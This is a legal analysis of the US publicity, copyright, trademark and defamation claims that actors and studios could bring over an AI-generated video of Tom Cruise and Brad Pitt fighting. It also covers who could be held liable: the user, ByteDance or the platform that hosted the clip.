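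The artist Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the late slapstick trio the Three Stooges, and the company that owned their publicity rights sued him. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court upheld an award of his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees. It accepted that the drawings were expression rather than advertising, and that selling them did not remove their constitutional protection. But it held that courts must weigh free speech against the right of publicity by asking how much the artist has added. The First Amendment protects an original work in which the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials", but the right of publicity prevails when the likeness is the "very sum and substance" of the work.

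The court compares the amount of imitation with the amount of new expression, which has to be about something other than the likeness. The artist's skill does not count. In close cases, the court can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the celebrity generally has no claim, but a work that does get its value mainly from that fame may still be transformative. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe might pass the test because they distort her image and comment on celebrity.

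Saderup complained that it was unjust to protect mockery but not respectful portraits. The court replied that the issue was who should collect the money from such portraits, not whether anyone should make them. This answer has little force against Robinson, who is not reported to have made any money from the video. In a footnote, the court left open whether a free work, such as a fan's non-profit T-shirt of a dead rock star, deserves more protection.

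Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the California Supreme Court applied the test to living people. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over a comic book about the villainous "Autumn brothers", who had their long white hair and albino features but were half human and half worm, and who died in an underground gun battle with the hero's party. The court held that the First Amendment protected the comic. Fans who wanted a picture of the Winters would not accept a drawing of the Autumns, so the comic hardly threatened the Winters' income. The court also held that it did not matter whether the comic was parody, satire or something else, or whether the publisher had used the Winters' fame to increase sales.

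### College quarterbacks in a video game

The video-game cases are the most useful precedents for Cruise and Pitt because they involve computer-made copies of real people. Electronic Arts (EA) sold a college football game whose players matched real ones in jersey number, height, weight, skin tone and hair colour. The game left out their names and changed their home towns. Sam Keller, a former quarterback for Arizona State and Nebraska, sued. The Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss his claim at an early stage because EA had recreated him "in the very setting in which he has achieved renown" (*In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation*, 2013, usually called *Keller*).

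The judges relied on a California decision about *Band Hero*, a game with realistic avatars of the rock band No Doubt. Players could make the avatars perform in outer space or sing songs the band would have refused to sing. The California court still found nothing transformative, because the avatars were exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A game about a dancing space reporter in the 25th century, allegedly based on the singer Kierin Kirby, had been found transformative because its makers had created a new character.

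Ryan Hart, a quarterback at Rutgers University, won a similar ruling under New Jersey law in the Third Circuit's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc.* (2013). EA conceded for the purposes of the appeal that it had violated his right of publicity, so the court had to consider only its free speech defence. The court reasoned, in Smolla's (2013) summary, that the digital Hart did what the actual Hart did, and that this was not transformative. Players could alter the avatar's appearance, but the court gave this little weight because much of the game's appeal was in using the real teams.

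Judge Thomas dissented in *Keller* because he thought the game's creative parts outweighed the likenesses. He warned that the majority's reasoning would endanger films about historical figures. The majority disagreed, since people may buy other kinds of work for the artist's expression rather than for a copy of a celebrity. In *Keller v. EA*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013) cited a colleague's view that the decision discriminated against games as a medium. De Havilland later lost her case, and the appeal court wrote that filmmakers need not give their work away to enjoy free speech. In *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, Tushnet (2018) remarked that one might now ask about sketch artists and game designers too.

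She has a point, because Zeta-Jones, who played de Havilland, was also supposed to look and behave like a real person. But de Havilland's character took up only about 4.2 percent of *Feud*, and the series told a story about her, whereas EA's game had Keller play football as he had in real life. The California Court of Appeal also doubted that the transformative-use test suits films at all. Neither its decision nor the one about *Band Hero* binds the state's Supreme Court, so the conflict between how courts treat films and games remains unresolved.

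### How the tests apply to the rooftop fight

The clip looks like a film but, like EA's game, contains computer-made copies of real people. None of the decisions above concerned a video made by generative AI, so lawyers on both sides would have to argue by analogy. Rosenfeld and Chamusco, who discussed the clip in March 2026, cited no ruling that had applied these tests to a generated likeness.

Robinson would first argue that the clip was a short piece of fiction and advertised no product. Under the Valentino case, an invented story about a film star has the same protection as a true one. He could add that the clip was a comment on AI and Hollywood, and that a video about replacing film stars arguably needs recognisable ones. His caption emphasised how little effort the fight had taken, and viewers immediately began to argue about whether actors and screenwriters would lose their jobs.

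A less obvious precedent also helps him. A magazine altered a photograph of Dustin Hoffman from the film *Tootsie*, replacing his body with another in newer clothes. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the image contained significant transformative elements, and noted that Hoffman himself complained that the picture was false. The fight in the video is false in the same way and, according to Peterson, it also puts famous faces on other people's bodies.

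The actors would answer that almost all of this expression is in the caption and the public reaction. Without the caption, viewers see two film stars fighting convincingly. The actors are on screen for most of the 15 seconds, not 4.2 percent of a long series, and they are doing what audiences pay to watch them do. The rooftop, the camera movements and the music are creative additions, but so were the outer-space concerts in *Band Hero*, and those did not protect the game. The clip's value also comes largely from the actors' fame, since a fight between two strangers would have drawn far fewer viewers. Fans of the Winter brothers would not have accepted half-worm villains as a substitute, but audiences may well accept a convincing imitation of Cruise, so a producer who can generate such a scene may not need to hire the actors.

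On transformation alone, the actors have the better argument. The strongest counterargument comes from the case over Hoffman's photograph, but the court mentioned transformation only in passing, and *Keller* later addressed it directly. Robinson would probably still win in California, because he sold nothing and the California Supreme Court framed its rule around imitation "for commercial gain". The free-speech defence would matter more under the Illinois replica rule, which on its face covers free posts. Illinois courts would not have to apply California's test to that defence.

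The talking version has a better chance of passing the transformative-use test than the silent fight, even though it is much more insulting, because its absurd dialogue about Epstein and Russia adds more new expression. This follows from the view in *Comedy III* that the right of publicity protects a celebrity's income and is not a means of censoring unflattering portrayals. An actor who objects to the insult needs a different claim, such as defamation.

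It also matters how early a court can decide the case. California lets a defendant ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit early if it targets speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show that his case has at least minimal merit. In *Winter*, the judges compared the comic with the musicians and decided for themselves whether it was transformative. In *Keller*, however, the Ninth Circuit treated transformation as a question of fact, so EA could win at that early stage only if no reasonable jury could have found against it. If Robinson relied on transformation alone, he might face an expensive trial.

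### A synthetic lead, a lookalike and a satire

Suppose a studio makes a two-hour spy film with a generated Cruise in the lead role, without his consent. The studio could argue that the plot, script and other characters add far more original material than the rooftop clip contains, and it could quote the broad statements about films in *De Havilland*. But *Feud* depicted de Havilland as a person, while the spy film would depict a fictional agent and use Cruise as its actor. Studios normally pay for that work, and in *Zacchini* the justices saw no social purpose in letting someone take for free what he would normally pay for. Cruise should have the stronger case, although the language in *De Havilland* gives the studio a real chance.

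The answer changes if a generated Cruise appears as himself for five minutes in a film about Hollywood. That is close to *Feud*, where the California Court of Appeal refused to penalise a portrayal for being realistic. An actor in make-up could play the part without Cruise's permission, and it is not obvious why using a generated face should require it. The best reason to require permission is that the court attributed some of *Feud*'s value to its cast, and a generated face may have no performer behind it.

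A comedian who looks like Cruise does not need his permission to play him in a sketch that makes fun of his public image as an actor who does his own stunts. Courts have similarly protected baseball cards that caricatured the players. But resemblance and a comic tone alone are not enough. In 1981 a New Jersey federal court found that Elvis Presley's estate would probably win against an impersonator who staged an entire Elvis concert, which the judge distinguished from occasional imitation for humour or criticism. Hallmark sold a humorous birthday card that showed Paris Hilton as a waitress, much as in an episode of her reality show, and the Ninth Circuit declined to rule that the card was transformative as a matter of law.

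If someone generated the same sketch with Seedance instead of hiring the comedian, the joke would be the same, so the First Amendment should still protect it. The exact copy of Cruise's face would make the sketch more imitative, which weighs against protection, but the sketch would still consist mainly of the joke.

A satire of AI is easier to defend when the satire is in the video itself. For example, in a video captioned as AI-generated satire, the generated Cruise and Pitt could stop fighting halfway through, discover that a studio owns both their faces, and argue over who gets paid for the fight. The likenesses would then be raw material for a comment on the technology, and the video should pass the test for much the same reason that Warhol's portraits might. It would probably pass without the caption too. The proposed NO FAKES Act has its own exceptions for satire and news, but the constitutional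 defence does not depend on them.

### Whether an AI label changes the result

Labelling a plain imitation does not make it transformative. In *Keller*, EA proposed a more generous test from trademark law, under which an artistic work is generally protected unless it explicitly misleads people about its source. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because the right of publicity "protects the celebrity, not the consumer". Keller complained that EA had taken the value of his work on the field, and that complaint did not depend on buyers thinking he was involved in the game. Similarly, the broadcast in Zacchini's case made clear whose act it was and urged viewers to see it in person, but the station still had no constitutional immunity.

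Robinson's caption therefore helps him little on this point. It told people that the fight was artificial, but it did not change how closely the faces resembled Cruise's and Pitt's or how closely the scene resembled their films.

A label can still help in other ways. It may be part of the work's message, as in the satire about the studio, where viewers must know the faces are synthetic to get the joke. It also matters under laws that depend on deception, such as Washington's definition of a forged likeness and the Illinois exception for fictional depictions. It might weaken a claim over the voices in the talking version, since the test in Tom Waits's case was whether the imitation would fool listeners.

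A state law requiring labels on all generated video would itself restrict speech, because it would compel people to add words to their films. Rosenfeld and Chamusco expect courts to test any compulsory watermark or disclosure against the First Amendment.

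## Copyright, false endorsement and defamation as other grounds for a claim

The studios had an easier case to make than Cruise or Pitt. Copyright covers free copies too, so a studio that owns a character such as Darth Vader doesn't have to show that anyone used him to sell something. Five studios sent ByteDance written objections within about a week of Seedance 2.0's launch.

### Six letters in eight days

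Disney sent ByteDance the first letter on Friday 13 February. Its outside lawyer accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters", including Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Paramount Skydance wrote the next day about *South Park*, *Star Trek*, *The Godfather* and other titles, saying ByteDance had obviously trained its models on them without consent, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*. Warner Bros. and Netflix wrote on Tuesday 17 February, and Sony wrote later that week. On Friday 20 February the MPA sent the sixth letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. Axios did not list the MPA's other two members,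 Universal and Amazon's film business, among the studios that had written separately.

Netflix made the most explicit threat, of "immediate litigation". Its complaint cited details as small as a silver gown worn by one *Bridgerton* character, and it said an official ByteDance account had promoted imitations of the show with its name as a hashtag, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Warner Bros. argued that users were not the root cause, because Seedance came "pre-loaded" with the studio's characters. When ByteDance promised to prevent "unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users", the MPA likewise replied that ByteDance itself had trained its model on the studios' works and released it without guardrails, Davies reported in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.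 The MPA gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done.

The many passages that reporters quoted from these letters concern films, series and characters. The MPA objected to copies of "distinctive characters and other copyright-protected elements". ByteDance's promise mentioned likeness, but the MPA's published reply to it did not. The closest thing to a passage about actors is Piracy Monitor's remark that the studios had identified "reproductions of cast members" along with copied scenes and costumes. Even there, a studio has its own reason to mention a cast member's face, because it is evidence that someone copied the character he plays. This focus on the studios' works is a little odd, since Davies traced the whole backlash to the video of Cruise and Pitt.

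Senators Blackburn and Welch paid slightly more attention to actors in their letter of 17 March to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They wrote that responsible companies respect "intellectual property and personal likeness protections", and they warned of lawsuits over "deepfake abuses" as well as copyright, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. But the passages her office published cite only copyright law and the clause of the Constitution behind it, not any law that protects a likeness. The senators demanded that ByteDance shut Seedance down and remove unlicensed intellectual property from its data, which would mainly help copyright owners. They also complained that a user claimed to have copied an expensive shot from the racing film *F1* for nine cents. Pitt starred in *F1*, but any claim over the copied shot would belong to whoever owns the film.

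As of 6 March, nobody had filed a notable lawsuit over Seedance, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026). Still, a similar case suggests that the studios' threats were serious. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued the companies behind MiniMax, whose Hailuo program also generates video from text. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a federal court refused to dismiss the case. The court accepted that dozens of characters were distinctive enough for copyright protection apart from their films. It also found that sample pictures generated by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produced infringing images. A lawyer for Cruise could run the same test with his client's name, and it might work just as well to show that Seedance copies his face, but copyright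 does not cover faces.

### Who owns a face, and who owns a film

US copyright protects original works of authorship fixed in a lasting form. It does not cover Brad Pitt's face, because a face has no author. A photographer can stop people from copying her picture of him, but she has no rights in the face itself, and another photographer can take a similar picture. In Bette Midler's case, Judge Noonan wrote that a voice is not copyrightable either, because its sounds are not fixed.

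Actors seldom own the copyright in their recorded film performances. Under the Copyright Act, an employer counts as the author of a "work made for hire", and an actor's contribution to a film can qualify if both sides agree in writing, as studio contracts routinely provide. Cruise and Pitt also produce films, but a producer's credit or a share of the profits does not by itself make someone a copyright owner.

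Cindy Lee Garcia, an actor, claimed a separate copyright in her own film performance. She had acted for a few days in what she believed was an adventure film, but its maker used five seconds of her footage in *Innocence of Muslims* and dubbed over her lines with an insult to the prophet Muhammad. She received death threats. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sympathised with her but rejected her copyright claim and refused to order Google to take the film off YouTube. It reasoned that her theory could give each of the thousands of extras in an epic a separate copyright. Cruise and Pitt have less basis for such a claim than Garcia did, because they gave no performance for the clip.

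Owning a character also does not give a studio rights to the actor's likeness. A company licensed two characters from the sitcom *Cheers* from Paramount and put robots resembling them in airport bars without the consent of the actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger. The Ninth Circuit let the actors sue in 1997, reasoning that an actor does not lose control of his likeness by playing a part. Disney made the same distinction in December 2025, when it licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator Sora but excluded actors' likenesses and voices, Information Age reported.

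### When copyright law displaces the right of publicity

Copyright law can also block an actor's claim. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces, or preempts, a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. A publicity claim over a video could meet both conditions if the actor is essentially objecting that someone showed the video.

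In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment Inc* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted the singer Debra Laws's claims over the use of her voice and name. Sony had obtained a licence to sample her song "Very Special" in "All I Have", by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Sony used Laws's actual recording, whereas Ford's agency had imitated Midler's voice. If Laws could veto the licensed use, the licence would be worth much less.

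In *Maloney v. T3Media, Inc.* (2017), former college athletes sued a company that sold licences to download photographs of them from a sports archive. They lost for similar reasons. The Ninth Circuit said that a person can sue when someone uses his likeness on merchandise or in advertising. But when a copyrighted photograph of him is distributed for personal use, the court called the claim "little more than a thinly-disguised copyright claim", as quoted by the law firm CDAS. Fenwick's *Litigation Alert* explains that the court contrasted an earlier case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch had used photographs of surfers to advertise T-shirts. The surfers' claim survived even though the photographs were copyrightable.

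Tushnet (2017) thought the decision about the athletes confused the law further. She suggested reading it as a decision about conflict preemption, in which a state law is overridden because it obstructs a federal one, and not about the wording of section 301. On her reading, the main question is whether a publicity claim would stop copyright owners from using their own work.

Robinson could cite the athletes' case because he distributed a video for people to watch and didn't put anyone's face on merchandise, but the case would be a poor fit for two reasons.

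A program imitated Cruise's and Pitt's faces instead of capturing them, which makes the case more like Midler's than Laws's. In Laws's case, the Ninth Circuit was also protecting a copyright holder, whereas Robinson may not hold a copyright in the clip. US law requires a human author, and his boast about typing two lines would not help him show that he was one. This second distinction is weaker, because some courts have held that section 301 can displace state claims even over material that copyright does not protect.

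The Copyright Act is unlikely to preempt a claim over the clip under California law. The risk of preemption is greater for newer laws such as the Illinois replica rule, which covers free posts as well as the merchandise and advertising that the Ninth Circuit treated as safe from preemption. Preemption would probably defeat a claim by Cruise if a studio licensed real footage from his old films and someone cut it into a new fight.

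### False endorsement

Federal trademark law gives celebrities a claim that requires neither a copyright nor a registration. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act forbids a use of a name, symbol or other sign that is likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsored or approved goods or services. An actor would have to prove that:

1. the public recognises his identity;
2. the defendant used it in commerce, in connection with goods or services;
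3. the use is likely to make people think he endorsed or approved them;
4. it harmed his commercial interests, or is likely to.

Vanna White and Tom Waits both sued under section 43(a) and California law. The Ninth Circuit let White take her federal claim to a jury. It upheld Waits's federal claim too, but struck out the $100,000 awarded on it because his other damages already covered the same loss.

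The third element is the most likely to fail in a claim against Robinson. He named Seedance in his caption, and people who thought Cruise and Pitt had taken part would not have argued about whether AI was about to replace them. An actor could reply that confusion about approval is enough, because a viewer may know that a face is synthetic and still assume that the actor licensed it. That assumption becomes more natural as licensing deals spread. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence, usually a survey, and nobody has published one about the clip.

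Robinson would also have a free-speech defence. Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, and in 1989 a federal appeals court in New York held that the Lanham Act generally does not apply to an artistic use of a celebrity's name unless the use has no artistic relevance or explicitly misleads people. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply this test to Sam Keller's publicity claim, but on the same day used it to reject a Lanham Act claim against EA by the former American football player Jim Brown. The Supreme Court narrowed the defence in 2023, but only for defendants who use another's trademark to brand their own goods, which Robinson did not do. The label on the clip is therefore a good defence to a Lanham Act claim, though it does little against a publicity claim.

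ByteDance would have a weaker defence against a false endorsement claim if it had put the fight video on its launch page. People often assume that a company has paid the film star in its advertisement, and a small "made with AI" note would not correct that assumption.

### Trademarks in a persona

By January 2026 the actor Matthew McConaughey had obtained eight US trademark registrations as a defence against AI imitations. They cover short clips of him, including one of him standing on a porch, and a recording of his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright". To win a lawsuit over a registered mark, owners must show that they own a valid mark and that the defendant used it or a close imitation in commerce without permission, in connection with goods or services, in a way that is likely to confuse people. Registration makes ownership and validity much easier to prove.

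A trademark identifies the source of particular goods or services. Matthew McConaughey's registrations protect certain clips and sounds used for that purpose, but they do not make his face a trademark. Tiger Woods's licensing company sued the publisher of a painting of his victory at the Masters golf tournament. In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the company was in effect asking it to treat every image of Woods as a trademark.

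Suppose Cruise had registered a three-second clip of himself sprinting as a trademark. Use in connection with goods or services would be the element most likely to fail, because Robinson used Cruise as a character in a scene and not as a brand. The rooftop fight would also resemble the clip only in showing the same man. The registration would be more useful against a company that sold running shoes with a generated copy of the sprint. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, adds that trademarks may be unavailable to actors in minor roles. Buyers can't tell who made a product from an unknown actor's voice.

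### The invented confession

None of these claims is about the insult of being shown saying something one never said. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she worried less about Disney's losses than about the "personal, moral, emotional harms" to people such videos imitate. Defamation and false light come closest to addressing those harms, but they matter mainly for the version of the fight with dialogue, in which the imitation Cruise confesses to killing Jeffrey Epstein.

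To win a defamation claim, Cruise would have to prove that Robinson published a false statement of fact about him to other people and that it tended to damage his reputation. As a public figure, he would also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Robinson knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Robinson certainly published the video, and a murder accusation is plainly damaging. The fact that the imitation of Cruise spoke the words is no defence. In a 1991 case about a magazine profile, the Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can defame the person supposedly quoted, and gave the example of a public official falsely quoted as admitting a conviction for a serious crime.

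The element of defamation most likely to fail is the statement of fact. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell over a fake interview in *Hustler* magazine in which he described drunken sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A film star shouting about "our Russia operations" during a rooftop fight is not much more believable, especially under a caption that credits an AI tool. Malice would also be hard to prove. Robinson knew that the confession was invented, but in Olivia de Havilland's case the California Court of Appeal held that writing fiction about a real person is not in itself malice. She would have had to show that the makers meant viewers to believe something false and defamatory, or recklessly ignored that risk.

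Pitt's defamation case is weaker still, because the video shows him making an accusation, not confessing to a crime. The silent fight would hardly support a claim by either man, since audiences have seen both of them in fight scenes for decades.

The result could be very different if someone extracted the audio of the confession and posted it without the caption as a leaked recording. Listeners would not see the rooftop or the stuntmen, which show that the scene is fictional, and the person who posted it would know that they were likely to believe it was real. Cruise would then have a strong claim against that person, though still not against Robinson.

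False light is a privacy claim that does not require damage to reputation. In California, Cruise would have to show that Robinson gave wide publicity to something that put him in a false light, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that Robinson acted with actual malice. The confession is offensive enough, but the claim would probably fail for the same reason as the defamation claim, because viewers who recognise the video as fiction would not come to believe anything false about Cruise. For the silent fight, offensiveness is the weaker element. De Havilland lost her false-light claim partly because the court did not think a reasonable person would find the portrayal highly offensive. Cruise could not bring the claim in New York, whose courts do not recognise it.

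## Who is liable: the user, the toolmaker or the platform

Most of the claims discussed so far would be against Robinson, the independent filmmaker who posted the clip. But ByteDance built the program that generated the two faces, and X showed them to more than a million people. Either company could pay a large award more easily than Robinson could. An actor suing ByteDance would have to show that the company itself used his likeness. If he sued X, he would have to overcome a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

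### Robinson

Robinson knew whose faces he was posting, but there is no sign that he wanted to hurt either actor or pass the fight off as real footage. He seems mainly to have wanted to show what the program could do. A harmless motive does not excuse knowingly using someone's likeness, though it would make punitive damages less likely.

Tennessee law may give the actors as good a claim against Robinson as the Illinois replica rule does. Since July 2024, Tennessee has made people liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public when they know that person did not authorise it, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap. The law firm WSGR notes that even non-commercial deepfakes could create liability. Robinson could still rely on the First Amendment.

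Suing the user who posted the video would achieve little. He has no reported profits for the actors to recover, and in California they might risk having to pay his legal fees to seek $750 each in damages. A court could order him to delete his post, but others had already copied it. A judgment might make other users more careful, but it would not prevent them from entering the same two-line prompt into Seedance 2.0.

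### Does ByteDance use a face when its model generates one?

California and New York both require the defendant to have used the claimant's identity. ByteDance did not choose Cruise or Pitt, write the caption or post the video, so it could argue that it only supplied a tool, as a pencil maker does, and did not use either actor's identity.

The comparison with a pencil is weak because a pencil's user has to draw the likeness, whereas Seedance generates it. ByteDance also charges for the service. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that some providers charged $0.30 per second of video after the model's wider release. At that price, a clip as long as the rooftop fight would cost $4.50. The commercial requirement, the main weakness of the claim against Robinson, is therefore easier to meet against ByteDance. It is harder to show that ByteDance used the faces and, in California, that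 it did so knowingly.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed ruling on a similar question concerns voices. Lovo sells subscriptions to Genny, a program that reads text aloud in artificial voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, sued Lovo in 2024. The judge had to assume their allegations were true.

In 2019 and 2020, Lovo approached the actors through the freelance website Fiverr without giving its name. An employee told Lehrman that his recordings were for internal, academic research and paid him $1,200. Another user, allegedly one of Lovo's founders, told Sage she was reading test scripts for radio ads and paid her $400. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

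In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) let some of their claims go ahead.

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | Lovo's messages promised to limit how it used the recordings |
| New York sections 50–51 | Goes ahead | A cloned voice counts as the person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
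| Copyright in Sage's recording | Goes ahead | Lovo played part of it in a pitch to investors |
| Copyright, for training Genny | Fails, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned voices | Fails | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
| Federal false endorsement | Fails | The actors' voices were mainly the service they sold, not a sign of its source |
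| Fraud and other common-law claims | Fail | They mostly duplicated the contract claim or the New York statute |

Lovo argued that New York law does not cover digital replicas of living people, because the legislature wrote a separate rule for replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the legislature had no need to add a rule for the living because New York's highest court had already held in Lindsay Lohan's case that a computer-generated image can be a portrait. He saw no reason to treat voices differently and did not think Lovo could escape liability by giving the clones invented names. He also rejected the argument that copyright law preempts the New York statute.

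This helps Cruise and Pitt in two ways. A generated face should count as a likeness in New York even if the clip contains no photograph of the actor. The four elements Oetken listed also do not include knowledge, so ByteDance could not defeat the claim just by saying it did not know what Robinson was making. But the actors would have to show a use within New York, and in February 2026 Seedance was officially available only in China. A claim over a newer clip would be easier because ByteDance later added the model to its video-editing app CapCut for paying customers in several regions, including the United States.

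The case is less helpful on whether ByteDance used the faces at all. Lovo chose two people, copied their voices, gave the copies stage names and advertised them. One copy, Kyle Snow, was allegedly the program's default voice. Nobody has shown that ByteDance singled out Cruise or Pitt in this way. New York courts define a trade purpose as one that would draw customers to a business, so the actors could argue that people pay for Seedance partly because it can generate film stars. But a judge could accept everything Oetken wrote about replicas and still hold that only Robinson used Cruise's and Pitt's faces.

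Lovo also did not raise a free-speech defence, which ByteDance would. Cruise and Pitt have no contract with ByteDance, so they could not sue for breach of contract. They could bring the same consumer-protection claim only if ByteDance had promised its customers rights that ByteDance did not have.

Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could also be liable to the actors. A user who pays for a replica and is promised "full commercial rights" may therefore still have to pay the person it imitates.

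The time limits may be the most urgent part of Oetken's decision for Cruise and Pitt. A section 51 claim expires one year after first publication, so a claim over Robinson's original post would probably expire around 10 February 2027. Republishing the material can start a new period. Oetken thought this exception might cover Genny because it kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices. By the same reasoning, each new Seedance video of Cruise might give him another year to sue ByteDance.

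### Later cases about voices and faces

Several other AI companies have faced similar lawsuits since Lovo, but the rulings so far have been preliminary. In October 2026, Coats reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the former radio host David Greene. The case concerns an artificial voice in NotebookLM, a Google program that can turn documents into spoken discussions.

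The case against Suno, whose program generates songs, bears more directly on whether ByteDance is liable. The singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued the company in a Massachusetts federal court on 31 August 2026, complaining that users could get imitations of a musician's work by typing the musician's name. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) noted that their claims do not depend on copyright infringement. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (2026), in the newsletter The Tokyo Ticker, Suno replied that a prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, and that nobody owns a style. Suno also argued that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech, as Klein (2026) reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*.

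ByteDance could make the first of these arguments, but the one about style would not help it much. Someone who types "Jason Isbell" may just want a certain kind of country song, but a user who names Tom Cruise probably wants a video that shows him.

On 25 November the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case because the musicians had amended their complaint the day before, adding The Chicks and 15 other acts. The denial, reported in Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026), was not a ruling on the merits, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint.

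In the pending case that may be closest to Seedance in its technology, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its chatbot Grok generated. In September 2026 a California federal judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling did not decide whether the company is liable. Sexual images raise different legal issues from a fight scene, so even a final judgment for the women might not help Cruise or Pitt.

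### Is training on an actor's image a use?

An actor could also argue that ByteDance used his likeness before Robinson typed a prompt, by training Seedance on pictures of him. The musicians suing Suno make this argument about sound, saying that the company encoded their identities into its model and sold the result, according to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026). Section 3344 covers using a likeness "in" products, so Cruise could argue that training put his face in Seedance.

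The right of publicity normally depends on people recognising someone, which weakens this theory. Suppose ByteDance trained its model on every Tom Cruise film but blocked all videos that looked like him, so customers never saw his face. Now suppose it trained the model on no pictures of Cruise, and a user produced a perfect imitation by uploading a photograph. Only the second case looks like a violation, even though it involves no training on Cruise. Midler's case supports this view, because the commercial did not use her own voice.

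Treating training as a use of a person's likeness could also create a very large number of claims. If a model was trained on videos of a million identifiable people, and each could recover California's minimum of $750, the total would be $750 million before anyone generated a clip. A court might also decide that a complaint about copying films into a training set is in substance a copyright claim, which federal law would preempt.

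Training is more useful to the actors as evidence of what ByteDance knew. If its data contained thousands of clips labelled "Tom Cruise", the company would struggle to claim it did not know its model could generate him. Suno seems to recognise this risk, since it stresses that its training data has no field for an artist's name. ByteDance has not disclosed its data, so the actors would probably have to sue to find out what it contains.

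The new complaint against Suno may help separate liability for training from liability for output. It covers the company's v6 model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians say v6 still imitates them by name. If that part of the case succeeded, it would suggest that a company can be liable for what its model generates even when it had permission to use all the training material.

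Other cases about training have not settled the question. Lehrman and Sage rewrote their training claim, which concerns copyright in their recordings, not the right of publicity. In its October *Reply Memorandum of Law* (2025), Lovo called the new version "conclusory" and "speculative" and asked Oetken to dismiss it again. No decision on that request was known as of December 2026. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies were seeking dismissal in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

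ByteDance must defend a lawsuit about training, but not about anyone's likeness. YouTube creators accuse it of scraping millions of videos to train its video generators, including an earlier model called MagicVideo. In early October 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case, as MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported. She found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

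### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee has tried to avoid the argument about what counts as a use by making some toolmakers liable for the tool itself. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091*, the bill that became the ELVIS Act of 2024, an actor suing a toolmaker would have to prove that:

1. the company distributed or made available an algorithm, program or other tool;
2. the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness";
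3. the company knew that the individual had not authorised this.

An app that only made Tom Cruise videos would fit the description if its maker knew he had not consented. So would an add-on that teaches a video model to draw Brad Pitt's face. Seedance is a much harder case because people can use it to make cartoons, advertisements or a video of somebody serving pizza, and nothing suggests that its primary purpose is to imitate Cruise, Pitt or any other particular person.

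DWT (2024) read the law more broadly, as aimed at those responsible for any AI platform that lets users generate audio. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "primary". DWT also quoted a version of the clause without the words "particular, identifiable", which narrow the enacted law. WSGR was more cautious and said it was not yet clear how courts would interpret "primary purpose or function".

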